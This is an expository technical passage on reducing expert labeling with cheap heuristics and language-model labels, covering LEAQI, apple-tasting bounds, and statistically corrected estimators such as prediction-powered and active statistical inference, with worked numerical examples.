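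In a second test, the heuristics were classifiers trained on undistorted digits or on digits with other kinds of distortion, so their errors were more likely to be systematic. WL-AC needed about 40% as many expert queries as random selection without a heuristic, and 56% as many as active learning without one. This suggests that the method can save labels even when κ is not 1. The experiments did not include Zhang and Chaudhuri's algorithm, so they don't show which method is better for a biased heuristic.

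*Fast Learning Using Weak Supervision* (2020) takes another approach, in which the cheap labels don't have to approximate the expert's. The theory assumes a numerical representation of the items from which the expert's label is easy to predict and the cheap label is possible to predict. A program can then learn the representation from many cheap labels and use a few expert labels for the final step. With n expert labels and on the order of n² cheap ones, the excess error can fall as 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n. For 100 expert labels and 10,000 cheap ones, the excess error would be on the order of 1% instead of 10%, ignoring constants. A systematic difference between the two kinds of label does no harm if the assumption holds. However, the theory takes the expert labels as given, so it doesn't address which items the expert should label.

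## LEAQI: learning when unchecked labels give no feedback

In each round, Zhang and Chaudhuri's algorithm gets both the heuristic's and the expert's labels for a random sample of items, so its difference classifier also learns from disagreements it would have missed. LEAQI (Learning to Query for Imitation), by Brantley and colleagues, trains its difference classifier only on items it has sent to the expert, mostly ones on which the classifier predicted a disagreement. When the classifier predicts agreement, LEAQI adds the heuristic's label to the training data without checking whether the expert would have agreed. This is *one-sided feedback*, in which the program learns whether a prediction was right after only one of the two possible predictions.

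Suppose a program has to mark people's names in a text, and the heuristic is a list of known names. The list leaves 10,000 words unmarked, including 300 surnames that it lacks. The difference classifier flags 100 of these surnames and nothing else, and the expert corrects them all. The other 200 enter the training data as ordinary words, and the program has no record that the classifier missed them. If they are mostly foreign surnames, the program will learn to leave foreign surnames unmarked.

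Suppose the expert also labels a random 5% of the 9,900 unflagged words. Those 495 checks would find about ten missed surnames, enough to reveal the problem and start training the difference classifier on what it misses. LEAQI deliberately makes such checks, and most of its design concerns how often to make them.

### Labeling a sentence word by word

*Imitation learning* trains a program to copy an expert's decisions. Brantley and colleagues use it to label the words of a sentence one at a time, from left to right. At each word, the *state* is the sentence together with the labels the program has given to the earlier words. The *policy* is the rule the program uses to choose a label in each state.

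The earlier labels may be wrong, and a program trained only on sentences with correct earlier labels would have no practice in continuing after its own mistakes. DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, therefore lets the program label sentences partly by itself. DAgger asks the expert for the right label in every state that comes up, adds the answers to the training data and retrains the program. The largest dataset that Brantley and colleagues used has 14,987 sentences of 14.5 words on average, so one pass through it would take about 217,000 expert labels.

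LEAQI follows DAgger's general plan but uses far fewer expert labels. The learned policy labels the whole sentence, because mixing in the expert's decisions, as DAgger does, would take more queries.

### One word through the algorithm

The paper's example is a sentence about the computer scientist Clarence Ellis, which begins "After completing his Ph.D., Ellis worked at Bell Labs". The program has to mark people, organizations and other named entities. The heuristic marks "Bell Labs" as an organization, which is correct, but fails to mark "Ellis" as a person. When the program reaches "Labs", Brantley and colleagues' algorithm proceeds as follows:

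1. Measure the policy's certainty, which is the gap between its highest and second-highest scores for the possible labels.
2. Select the word for labeling with probability b/(b + certainty), where b is a positive number that the user chooses. If the word is not selected, move on without collecting a label.
3. Ask the difference classifier whether the expert would disagree with the heuristic.
4. If it predicts disagreement, query the expert. If it predicts agreement, usually accept the heuristic's label, but sometimes query the expert anyway.
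5. Add the label to the policy's training data. If the label came from the expert, also record whether the heuristic agreed, and use this to train the difference classifier.

After each sentence, the program retrains the policy and the difference classifier. The first difference classifier always predicts disagreement, so at first the expert labels every selected word.

Brantley and colleagues set b to 0.5. If the top two labels tie, certainty is zero and the program always selects the word. The chance of selection falls to 50% at a gap of 0.5 and to 10% at a gap of 4.5. Suppose the gap for "Labs" is 0.5, the difference classifier predicts agreement, and the program checks 20% of such predictions. Then the word has a 50% chance of getting no label, a 40% chance of getting the heuristic's label and a 10% chance of getting the expert's. Because the heuristic is right about "Labs", asking the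 expert would gain nothing. For "Ellis", the same check would prevent a wrong label and give the difference classifier an example of a name that the heuristic misses.

The difference classifier receives only words the policy is uncertain about, so it trains on the same kinds of words it is applied to. Zhang and Chaudhuri get a similar benefit from training only inside the disagreement region. But LEAQI never revisits a heuristic label it has accepted. If the difference classifier later learns to flag foreign surnames, the ones it missed earlier keep their wrong labels in the training data.

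The published descriptions of LEAQI conflict. According to one sentence in the paper, the selection probability approaches 0 when the policy is very uncertain, but the formula gives a probability of 1. The pseudocode uses the value 1 for "agree" in one line and for "disagree" in another. In their poster, Brantley and colleagues describe switching some predictions from "disagree" to "agree", which would remove expert queries where they are most useful. The selection formula and the paper's explanation that the program checks some predictions of agreement are consistent with the method's purpose.

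### Apple tasting

The deliberate checks come from a problem called *apple tasting*, which takes its name from *Apple Tasting and Nearly One-Sided Learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992). A learner decides whether to taste or discard each apple in a series. Tasting a bad apple or discarding a good one is a mistake, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. The same researchers gave a general-purpose algorithm for the problem in *Apple tasting* (2000). *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives spam filtering as an example, since users often don't look at the messages that a filter classifies as spam.

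In LEAQI, tasting an apple means querying the expert, and a good apple is a word on which the expert disagrees with the heuristic. Tasting a bad apple wastes an expert query, while discarding a good one puts the heuristic's wrong label into the training data.

The basic method adds random checks to a learner designed for full feedback. Suppose that with full feedback, the learner would discard at most M₋ good apples and taste at most M₊ bad ones before learning to recognize both kinds. The method tastes every apple the learner would taste. When the learner would discard an apple, the method tastes it anyway with probability p and shows the learner the result.

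Each time a check finds a good apple, the learner uses up one of its M₋ possible errors of this kind. On average it takes about 1/p wrongly rejected apples for a check to find one, so the method discards at most about M₋/p good apples. With T apples in all, at most about pT checks turn up bad ones. The sum M₋/p + pT is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), which gives the bound that Raman and colleagues prove:

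expected mistakes ≤ M₊ + 2√(T M₋)

Here is the calculation for 10,000 words and a difference classifier that would miss at most four disagreements if it received full feedback. The last column assumes that a wrong label does as much harm as 25 wasted expert queries.

| Share of trusted labels checked | Wrong labels accepted, at most | Wasted checks, at most | Total if both count equally | Total if a wrong label counts 25 times |
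|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 100 | 500 | 10,100 |
| 2% | 200 | 200 | 400 | 5,200 |
| 10% | 40 | 1,000 | 1,040 | 2,000 |

If both mistakes count equally, the best checking rate is 2%. If a wrong label counts 25 times as much, the best rate is 10%, because it grows with the square root of the relative weight. The usual apple-tasting bound counts both mistakes equally, so a hospital or company that cares more about wrong labels than about extra queries should check more often than the rate based on that bound.

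### How often LEAQI checks

Nobody knows M₋ in advance. LEAQI therefore uses a variant called STAP, which calculates the checking rate from the results so far:

checking rate = √((m + 1)/t)

Here t is the number of words the expert has labeled, and m is the number of those the difference classifier got wrong. If the difference classifier has made 3 mistakes in 100 words, the rate is √(4/100), or 20%. With no mistakes in 100 words it is 10%, and with no mistakes in 10,000 it is 1%. The "+ 1" keeps the checks going even if they have found no mistakes.

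t rises only when the expert labels a word, so the rate falls slowly for words that the program usually trusts. If the checks never find a mistake, the expert labels about 600 of the first 10,000 trusted words, and the rate is still about 4% at the end.

If the difference classifier keeps making mistakes, the rate does not fall to zero. Suppose it always predicts agreement and the heuristic errs at random on 10% of words. The rate then settles at √0.1, or about 32%, however many words the expert has labeled. But if the heuristic's errors follow a pattern that the difference classifier learns after 40 mistakes, the rate falls to 20% after 1,000 expert labels and to 6% after 10,000. As with Zhang and Chaudhuri's algorithm, random errors require more expert queries than systematic errors that the classifier can learn, although random errors may do less harm in training.

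LEAQI keeps separate counts for each label the heuristic gives. In the entity task, both the heuristic and the expert label most words "no entity", so a single count would mainly reflect that label. LEAQI also raises the checking rate for common heuristic labels. It draws a random number from a distribution that leans further toward zero for more common labels, and checks the word if the number is below the calculated rate. If a label accounts for a share w of the expert-labeled words, the probability of a check is the calculated rate raised to the power 1 − w.

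Some invented counts for two labels show the effect:

| Heuristic's label | Words labeled by the expert | Mistakes of the difference classifier | Rate with common count | Rate with separate counts | Rate with adjustment for common labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entity | 900 | 9 | 20% | 11% | 80% |
| Person | 100 | 30 | 20% | 56% | 59% |

Separate counts move the checks to the less reliable label, "person". The adjustment then moves many checks back to "no entity". When the difference classifier predicts agreement on a selected word in that group, the program accepts the heuristic's label without a check only a fifth of the time.

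Brantley and colleagues added the adjustment because the rare words that a heuristic wrongly labels "no entity" are the ones the program most needs to find. A program that labeled every word "no entity" would be right on most words but would find no entities. With the adjustment, however, the heuristic saves fewer expert labels when it gives its most common answer, "no entity".

### When hidden errors are hard to find

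Later theory helps explain which heuristics lead to extra mistakes when feedback is one-sided. Suppose a dictionary is wrong about exactly one word in a large vocabulary. With full feedback, a program could trust every entry until it saw the faulty one, making one mistake. With one-sided feedback, it has to use queries to look for that word. Raman and colleagues show that over T words, the expected number of mistakes is at least √T/8 in the worst case, or about 12 for 10,000 words.

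They also describe a method that makes at most 1 + 2√T mistakes in this situation, or 201 for 10,000 words. The program uses the dictionary's label for a word until the word has come up 100 times, and then asks the expert. The faulty entry can cause at most 100 wrong labels before the program asks about it, and at most 100 different words can come up 100 times each.

Suppose the dictionary is right about exactly one word and wrong about all the others. The program can query the expert every time until it finds the exception, wasting only the query on that word. A heuristic that is almost always right is therefore harder to learn about than one that is almost always wrong. If a heuristic is wrong on 2% of words and the program checks a random 5%, it finds an average of one error per 1,000 words.

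Raman and colleagues prove that if some candidate classifier predicts every label correctly, the worst-case number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit, grows in proportion to √T, or grows in proportion to T, depending on the set of candidates. With full feedback, the √T case doesn't occur.

No real difference classifier is likely to be perfect, so the case without a perfect candidate is closer to LEAQI's. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long left this case open, and Raman and colleagues settled it up to a logarithmic factor. Their bounds depend on the *Littlestone dimension* L of the candidates, which is the number of mistakes an opponent could force on the best non-random learner if one candidate were perfect and feedback were complete. In the worst case over T words, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best candidate is between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT ln T). With L = 2 and 10,000 words, that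 is between 50 and about 1,290. The excess per word shrinks as T grows, so a program can learn from one-sided feedback even when the labels are noisy.

*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) proves that if a perfect candidate exists, a program that chooses its checks by a fixed rule can learn whenever one that chooses them at random can. The bound on mistakes for the fixed rule is on the order of √(LT log T), somewhat higher than the bound for random checks.

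A program that has all the items from the start can also choose their order, as a company can read all its job applications before deciding whom to interview. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) study this setting in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*. They find that if one of the candidate rules is perfect, the number of mistakes over n items follows one of four patterns: it stays below a fixed limit, grows without limit but no faster than log n, grows roughly in proportion to √n, or grows in proportion to n. By their criteria, the dictionary with one faulty entry is still in the √n group, so choosing the order would not eliminate the mistakes made in looking for the fault.

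*Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* (2026) tests two new apple-tasting algorithms on language-model cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and a more expensive one can take over. If the system keeps the cheap model's answer, the expensive model's answer remains unknown, just as the correct label remains unknown when LEAQI leaves a label unchecked. The paper reports that its algorithms effectively balance inference cost against accuracy. One algorithm estimates its uncertainty explicitly. The other avoids this calculation by building on an ordinary regression method, which makes it easier to use at scale. However, a more expensive model is not necessarily a reliable expert, and the two models may share errors.

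### Tests on three labeling tasks

Brantley and colleagues tested LEAQI on three tasks, each with a different kind of heuristic. A heuristic's *precision* is the share of the items it marks that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of the true items that it finds.

| Task | Sentences | Possible labels | Heuristic | Quality of the heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities in English | 14,987 | 5 | Lists of names from Wikipedia | Precision 88%, recall 27% |
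| Key phrases in English scientific text | 2,809 | 2 | Ranking of words and phrases without training labels | Precision 20%, recall 44% |
| Parts of speech in Modern Greek | 1,662 | 17 | Small dictionary from Wiktionary | Covers 10% of words and is right on 67% of those |

The three heuristics fail in different ways. For every 100 true entities, the name lists find 27 and wrongly mark about four other phrases, so nearly all their errors are omissions. For every 100 true key phrases, the ranking method finds 44, but it also marks 176 phrases that are not key phrases. The Greek dictionary labels every word it doesn't contain "other", so it is right on only about 7% of all words, plus the few for which "other" is correct.

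The simulated expert returned the best label according to the dataset's reference labels. For the policy and the difference classifier, Brantley and colleagues used word representations from BERT, a 2018 language model, or related models, and trained only a final layer. The program went through each dataset once. They measured its performance on separate test data after every 1,000 words and averaged three runs. They scored the first two tasks by F-score, which combines precision and recall, and the Greek task by the share of words labeled correctly.

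They compared LEAQI with DAgger and with ActiveDAgger, which doesn't use the heuristic and queries the expert only when the policy is uncertain. ActiveDAgger needed fewer expert labels than DAgger to reach the same performance. The improvement was large for key phrases, moderate for Greek and small for named entities. LEAQI queried the expert least on all three tasks.

Another way to use a heuristic is to give its label to the policy as an input feature, while the expert still provides all the training labels. This avoids wrong training labels. The feature helped modestly in some cases, but was less effective than LEAQI for key phrases and Greek. It didn't help with named entities, where all the methods performed about the same.

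In the named-entity experiment, LEAQI learned quickly from few queries, but using the heuristic left its final performance slightly below ActiveDAgger's. Brantley and colleagues suggest that the difference classifier became overconfident too soon, especially about the label "no entity", and they also mention a known mismatch between the development and test data. The name lists miss 73 of every 100 entities, and the heuristic labels all of these "no entity". Random checks keep some, but not all, of these errors out of the training data.

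To measure the effect of apple tasting, the researchers ran LEAQI without it. On named entities and key phrases, the program learned faster at first but leveled off at a substantially lower F-score. Using fewer queries for checks would explain the early speed, and an accumulation of uncorrected errors would explain the low final score. Having fewer expert labels in total could also account for part of the lower score, since each run passes over the data only once.

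Apple tasting had little effect on the Greek task. A good difference classifier for this dictionary would predict disagreement on more than 90% of words, and each such prediction leads to an expert query. The program therefore gets feedback on most of its predictions even without extra checks.

In another test, the heuristic chose labels at random, and LEAQI still performed at least as well as ActiveDAgger on all three tasks. The researchers explain that the difference classifier quickly learns to ignore such a heuristic and rely on the expert. This is reassuring for anyone who doesn't know how good their heuristic is, although the random heuristic was easy to detect in Greek, where it would agree with the expert on only one word in 17. For key phrases, which have two possible labels, it would agree half the time.

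### Bias and noise in the experiments

Brantley and colleagues say that learning from one-sided feedback is especially important if the heuristic is statistically biased. This is plausible because a policy that trains on many similar words can average out the heuristic's random errors but learns its systematic ones.

The experiments don't test this claim directly because they never vary bias and noise separately. The name lists, the ranking method and the dictionary are fixed procedures, so each would make the same mistakes on the same text every time. The random heuristic is the only noisy one, and its labels contain no information. No experiment uses a heuristic that is usually right but makes occasional random mistakes.

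The test without apple tasting is the best evidence for the claim, since the final score was lower when errors from two fixed heuristics went unchecked. But random errors might have lowered the score too. A direct comparison would randomly change the expert's labels until their precision and recall matched those of the name lists. If the checks matter because the lists are biased, removing the checks should lower the score more with the lists than with the randomly altered labels.

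### Limits of the method

Unlike Zhang and Chaudhuri's method, LEAQI has no theorem that bounds the number of expert queries or guarantees consistency for the whole procedure. Brantley and colleagues rely on DAgger's guarantee that good performance on individual words carries over to whole sentences. They assume that uncertainty sampling and the difference classifier together produce a good policy for individual words, and note that proving more is difficult even when the items are not part of a sequence.

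The effect of one wrong label also depends on how the task is scored. If the score is the share of words labeled correctly, one decision in a sentence of T words can change it by at most 1/T. If the score is F-score, one decision can in rare cases change it from zero to one or back, because that decision can determine whether the program finds any true entity.

The method may offer little on tasks with two possible labels. The paper gives the example of word segmentation, where the program decides whether a new word begins at each point in a text. If the difference classifier predicts that the expert disagrees with the heuristic, the expert's label must be the other one, so learning to predict disagreement may be as hard as learning to label, or harder. With 17 parts of speech, the classifier only has to predict whether the expert and the heuristic disagree, and the expert chooses among the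 other 16 labels. Yet LEAQI worked well for key phrases, which also have two labels, so the heuristic can still help on some two-label tasks.

The settings may have been more favorable than a new user could expect. Brantley and colleagues chose them using labeled data from the named-entity task, and call this "somewhat optimistic" because someone starting a new project would not have that data. But results on the other two tasks changed little when they tried other values of b and other learning rates for the difference classifier.

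A real expert also spends time reading, since an annotator has to read a sentence before labeling any word in it. Suppose reading a sentence takes as long as labeling five words, and LEAQI queries the expert about two words in a sentence of average length from the named-entity data. Compared with labeling every word, LEAQI saves 86% of the work if only labels are counted, and 64% if reading time is included.

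## Language-model labels in research: correcting an estimate with expert checks

LEAQI uses expert labels to train a program that will label new text. A researcher who has a language model label 10,000 documents often needs only one number, such as the share of documents that mention a side effect, or how much that share differs between two groups of patients. Even a small fraction of wrong labels can make this number wrong, though it can also be right when many labels are wrong. In this setting, the language model is the heuristic, and the expert is the person who would otherwise have read the documents.

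### A simulated drug study

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 health records of patients who took either a new antibiotic or an older drug. A researcher wants to know whether the new drug causes more adverse events, such as rashes. In the simulation it does, with a true logistic regression coefficient of 1.0, which works out to adverse events in 50% of patients on the new drug and 30% on the old one.

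No language model took part. Yang and Wang programmed three annotators with different kinds of error:

- The first flips the label of a random 15% of records.
- The second overlooks 25% of the events among patients on the new drug, but only 1% among the others.
- The third overlooks 3% of the events among patients on the new drug and 30% among the others.

The accuracies and coefficients in this table are the ones Yang and Wang report. The shares follow from the error rates.

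| Annotator | Accuracy | Events marked, new drug | Events marked, old drug | Difference | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100% | 50.0% | 30.3% | 19.7 points | 1.0 |
| First | 85.0% | 50.0% | 36.2% | 13.8 points | 0.62 |
| Second | 93.6% | 37.5% | 30.0% | 7.5 points | 0.37 |
| Third | 93.8% | 48.5% | 21.2% | 27.3 points | 1.43 |

(The third annotator's error rates imply an accuracy of about 94.7%, slightly above the reported figure.) The first annotator makes more than twice as many mistakes as either of the others, but its labels give the estimate closest to the true coefficient.

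To see why, write p for the true share of events in one group and r for the chance of a flip. The first annotator marks this share of the group's records:

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = r + (1 − 2r)p

The r at the front is the same for both groups, so it cancels when the researcher subtracts one share from the other. The result is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2r, which is 0.7 when the flip rate is 15%. Random flips therefore shrink a difference and may hide a small one, but on average they don't create one where none exists. If the researcher knows r, dividing the result by 1 − 2r recovers the true difference.

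The second annotator can create a difference where none exists. If 30% of patients in both groups had an adverse event, this annotator would mark 22.5% of the records for the new drug and 29.7% for the old one. The new drug would seem to prevent about a quarter of adverse events, even though the annotator would label 96% of records correctly. With 5,000 records in each group, the false difference is more than eight times its standard error. Adding more records would make it look more certain.

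Yang and Wang found differences between real language models too. They had eight models rescore essays from a trial of a literacy program with 5,494 first- and second-graders. The program's estimated effect was 0.44 using the human graders' scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 using the models' scores.

Noise may explain part of this drop. If the effects are measured in standard deviations, as effect sizes usually are, noise in the scores increases the standard deviation and so shrinks the effect. But if noise explained the drop, the model whose scores correlated best with the graders' (0.73) should have come closest to their result. Its estimate was rather modest, and the largest estimate came from a model with a correlation of only 0.65.

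### How often model labels change a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labeling errors would change a study's conclusions. They took 37 labeling tasks from published social science and had 18 models produce 13 million labels. For each task, they split the texts into two groups, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, or posts with and without the word "Trump", and tested whether a given label was more common in one group.

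They made 2,361 such comparisons. For each one, they ran the test with human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted an error if the model's labels led to a different conclusion from the human labels at the usual 5% significance level.

| Source of labels | False effect, if human labels show none | Missed effect, if human labels show one | Reversed effect, if human labels show one | Overall error |
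|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall error is the average of the rate of false effects and the combined rate of missed and reversed effects. Random labels rarely produce a false effect because they have nothing to do with the groups. GPT-4o's labels did so three times as often, which points to systematic errors. For several models and tasks, conclusions were also less reliable than with random errors at the same F-score. On one task, labels with an F-score of 93% led to wrong conclusions half the time.

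Some of these errors are due more to the 5% threshold than to the labels. Two sets of labels that differ slightly can give results on opposite sides of it, and Baumann and colleagues found the highest error rates where the human result was close to the threshold. If a real effect was too small to reach significance with the human labels, a model that detected it would count as wrong. The models tested are also old by now. The stronger ones did better, so current models may have lower error rates, although the improvement slowed as models got larger.

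The title alludes to "p-hacking", the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. In 94% of the comparisons where the human labels showed no effect, someone who wanted one could have found a model and prompt that produced a false effect.

Baumann and colleagues also tested ways of using a small number of human labels. When they simply replaced some of the model's labels with human ones, false effects still appeared in 30 to 38% of comparisons. A statistical correction called Confidence-Driven Inference reduced this to the nominal 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and a related method, Design-based Supervised Learning, also reduced it considerably. But the corrections raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels without the model's labels worked best, but it still led to wrong conclusions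 about 20% of the time.

### The corrected estimator

The corrections are based on a simple estimator that Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use as well. Write hᵢ for the model's label on item i and eᵢ for the expert's. Before seeing any expert labels, the researcher gives each item a query probability qᵢ and then draws at random which items the expert will check. The weight wᵢ is 1/qᵢ if the expert checks the item and 0 if not. The estimate of the average expert label over n items is

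(1/n) × Σ [hᵢ + wᵢ(eᵢ − hᵢ)]

The first part is the average of the model's labels. The second part adds the difference between the expert's label and the model's label for each checked item, weighted by 1/qᵢ to account for similar items that nobody checked.

As in Chen and colleagues' WL-AC, the weight averages 1, so the model's label cancels out and each item contributes eᵢ on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased whatever errors the model makes, as long as every query probability is known and above zero. If all items have the same query probability, the method is called *prediction-powered inference*.

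Suppose an expert checks a random 10% of each group's 5,000 records in the drug study with no true difference. The second annotator missed 375 events among patients on the new drug, and the expert finds about 37 or 38 of them. Each counts ten times, which adds 7.5 points to the marked share of 22.5% and brings it to 30%. In the other group, the correction adds 0.3 points to 29.7%, which also gives 30%, so the false difference disappears apart from chance variation.

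### The variance of the estimate

To find the size of this chance variation, rewrite the contribution of one item as

eᵢ + (wᵢ − 1)(eᵢ − hᵢ)

The first part varies because the sample contains some items and not others. The second part varies because of the random choice of items to check. It averages zero, and the variance of the weight is q × (1/q)² − 1 = 1/q − 1. The variance of the estimate is therefore

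(1/n) × { Var(e) + E[(e − h)² × (1/q − 1)] }

If the expert checked everything, q would be 1 and only the first term would remain. The second term comes from the missing expert labels and depends on the model's squared error.

The corrected difference between the groups has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points for the second annotator with 1,000 checks in all. The same 1,000 expert labels without the model would give a standard error of 2.9 points. Matching the corrected estimate's precision with expert labels alone would take about 3,700 of them.

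The model's labels reduce the variance only if their mean squared error is smaller than Var(e), the variance of the expert's labels. With k random checks among many items, the second term is roughly the model's mean squared error divided by k, while the variance without the model is Var(e)/k.

For yes-or-no labels, a model's mean squared error equals its error rate, and the variance of the expert's labels is p(1 − p), where p is the share of texts labeled yes. If a topic appears in 5% of texts, that variance is 0.0475. A model with 95% accuracy has a mean squared error of 0.05, so the researcher would get a slightly better estimate by ignoring it. A model with 99% accuracy would reduce the variance to about a fifth of what it would be without the model.

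Rare categories may be one reason the model labels added so little in Baumann and colleagues' tests. They turned every category into a separate yes-or-no question, and some of their tasks had more than 40 categories. Confidence-Driven Inference protects against useless model labels by multiplying them by a number estimated from the data. The estimate stays unbiased for any multiplier, because the model's label still cancels on average. If the model is unhelpful, the multiplier should be near zero, and the result will be about as precise as using the expert labels alone.

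The higher rate of missed effects has a simpler cause, the small number of expert labels. Baumann and colleagues count an effect as missed if the full set of human labels, often thousands, shows it and the test in question does not. With 100 expert labels and no model, a researcher would miss even the difference between 50% and 30% in the drug study about 45% of the time. The uncorrected method misses fewer effects because it treats thousands of faulty labels as if all were correct, but this also produces false effects.

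### The best items to check

With a fixed total number of checks, the researcher wants to choose which items the expert checks so that the average of s²/q is as small as possible while the average of q stays within the budget. Here s² is the expected squared difference between expert and model on a given kind of item, and s is its square root.

Slightly raising an item's query probability q reduces its term at a rate of s²/q². If this rate were higher for one item than for another, moving some query probability from the second to the first would lower the total. At the best allocation, the rate is therefore the same for every item, so s/q is constant and q should be proportional to s.

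Zrnic and Candès derive this rule and call it an "oracle" rule, since nobody knows s exactly. The expected squared difference is the squared bias plus the noise variance, as in the resident's nodule readings. Under the rule, an item with a bias of 2 and no noise therefore has the same query probability as an item with no bias and a noise standard deviation of 2.

Suppose a model that labels posts as hostile or not is wrong on 36% of sarcastic posts and 4% of other posts, and half of the posts are sarcastic. For yes-or-no labels, s² is the error rate, so s is 0.6 for sarcastic posts and 0.2 for the rest. The expert should therefore check sarcastic posts at three times the rate of other posts, even though the model's error rate on them is nine times as high.

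| Query probability | Sarcastic posts | Other posts | Average of s²/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all posts | 10% | 10% | 2.00 |
| Proportional to s | 15% | 5% | 1.60 |
| Proportional to the error rate | 18% | 2% | 2.00 |
| Halfway between the first and third | 14% | 6% | 1.62 |

The best rule lowers the average of s²/q by 20%. Checking in proportion to the error rate varies the checking rate too much and does no better than random checks. This is always true, because if q is proportional to s², then s²/q is the same for every item and its average equals the average under random checks.

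A common shortcut is to base the query probability on the model's stated uncertainty. Zrnic and Candès do this for yes-or-no labels, measuring uncertainty as twice the probability of the less likely label. If the model's stated probabilities are accurate and it always gives the likelier label, this uncertainty is proportional to the error rate, and querying in proportion to it gains nothing by itself. They also mix the resulting probabilities with a uniform rate. Such a mixture recovers almost all of the possible gain, as the last row of the table shows.

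For numerical labels, they train a second model, similar to a difference classifier, to predict the size of the first model's error. If the goal is to estimate a regression coefficient, the rule also multiplies s by a measure of the item's influence on that coefficient. In a regression of income on age, for example, people much younger or older than average have more influence than people of average age.

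Zrnic and Candès tested the method on existing data, using conventional machine-learning models instead of language models. The table shows how many expert labels the method saved while producing a confidence interval of the same width.

| Quantity to estimate | Saved compared with no model | Saved compared with random checks and the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | over 85% | about 25% |
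| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging after the 2020 election | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relation between age and income in California | about 80% | over 60% |
| Relation between two properties of proteins | over 75% | 20 to 25% |

In most of these cases, using the model's predictions helped more than choosing which items to check. That choice helped most in the income example, perhaps because errors in predicting income vary so much from person to person.

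### Bias and noise after refitting

The rule gives bias and noise equal weight only while the model stays the same. Suppose a model scores 10,000 essays, half handwritten and half typed. It scores every handwritten essay 2 points too low. Its scores for typed essays are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. Both groups have an expected squared error of 4, so a teacher with time to check 1,000 essays should check 10% of each group.

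After a few expert checks, a program can learn to add 2 points to the score of every handwritten essay. This removes the error in that group, so further checks there would correct nothing. No feature of a typed essay predicts its random error, so refitting the program cannot remove it. The best rule is then to use the remaining checks on typed essays.

| Stage | Handwritten essays checked | Typed essays checked | Standard error due to unchecked essays |
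|---|---|---|---|
| Before refitting | 10% | 10% | 0.060 points |
| After refitting, same checks | 10% | 10% | 0.042 points |
| After refitting, all checks on typed essays | 0% | 20% | 0.028 points |
| After refitting, with a few checks on handwritten essays | 1% | 19% | 0.029 points |

These figures don't include the few labels that reveal the bias. The last row is the sensible choice because it loses almost no precision and gives every essay some chance of an expert check, without which the estimator would be biased.

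Only the predictable part of the error disappears, and that may be less than the whole bias. If the data didn't show which essays were handwritten, the program could only add 1 point to every score, which would reduce the average squared error from 4 to 3. An error that is fixed for each text but follows no pattern the program can detect leads to expert queries just as noise does.

Refitting the model can bias the estimate. If the program trained on an essay's expert score and then predicted that score, its error would look smaller than it is on unchecked essays. Zrnic and Candès avoid this by going through the items one at a time and predicting each with the model fitted before that item's expert label arrived, so the item's contribution still averages to the expert's label.

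They tested refitting on the election survey with a model trained on only ten examples. Without refitting, choosing items by the model's uncertainty could be worse than choosing them at random. When the program updated the model after every 100 answers, it needed 30 to 35% fewer labels than random checks with the original model. In the income data, where they started with 100 examples and updated the model after every 1,000 answers, the reduction was 20 to 30%. The reduction grew with the number of labels collected, since the model was still improving after 10,000 examples.

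### Confident errors

Weighting by 1/q makes the estimate unbiased, but the estimate can vary widely when q is small. If the expert checks an item with probability 0.01 and finds an error, that error counts 100 times.

Suppose a model is confident about 5,000 of 10,000 texts, but has missed a topic in 100 of those 5,000. An expert checks each of the 5,000 with probability 1%. The chance that the checks find none of the errors is 37%, the chance that they find one is 37%, and the chance that they find more is 26%. Each error found raises the estimated share of texts on the topic by a full percentage point. These 100 errors alone give the estimate a standard error of 1 point, compared with 0.3 points if the expert had checked a random 10% of the texts.

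If the checks find no errors, the confidence interval will also be too narrow, because it is calculated from the differences the expert found. The guarantees for the intervals hold for large samples, but a few heavily weighted errors can make even a sample of 10,000 behave like a small one.

Zrnic and Candès's remedy is the uniform share mentioned earlier. If the budget is 10% and half of it is spread uniformly, every item has at least a 5% chance of being queried, and no error can count more than 20 times. Like LEAQI's checks of trusted labels, this uses some queries on items that seem safe. But a fixed uniform share may be too large for a model with reliable uncertainty scores and too small for one with poor scores.

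Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mixture from the data. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the expert about every item in a first batch, called the burn-in, and use the answers to estimate the model's squared error on each kind of item. These labels count toward the budget.
2. Define a series of rules between the original one and random checking. On the "geometric" path, the query probability is proportional to the original probability raised to the power 1 − ρ, where ρ runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the rule is unchanged, and at 1 every item has the same probability.
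3. For each ρ, calculate the largest variance that could result if the error estimates from the first step were themselves wrong by a limited amount.
4. Choose the ρ for which this worst case is smallest.

The third step is essential when the original rule comes from the same error estimates. Without it, the method would always choose a ρ of 0, because the original rule is already the best one according to those estimates. The larger the mistakes the researcher allows for, the further the choice moves toward random checks.

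At the midpoint of the geometric path, the query probability is proportional to the square root of the original probability. If the original rule follows an accurate error rate, as with a well-calibrated model and yes-or-no labels, the midpoint is exactly the best rule. This may help explain why the geometric path performed best of the three paths Li and colleagues compared on the election survey.

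They prove that for large samples, the variance is no higher than with the original rule or with random checks, provided the program estimates the best ρ accurately. They also compare all three approaches on the election survey, the income data and three text-labeling tasks. They measure each approach by its *effective sample size*, the number of random checks that would give an equally precise estimate.

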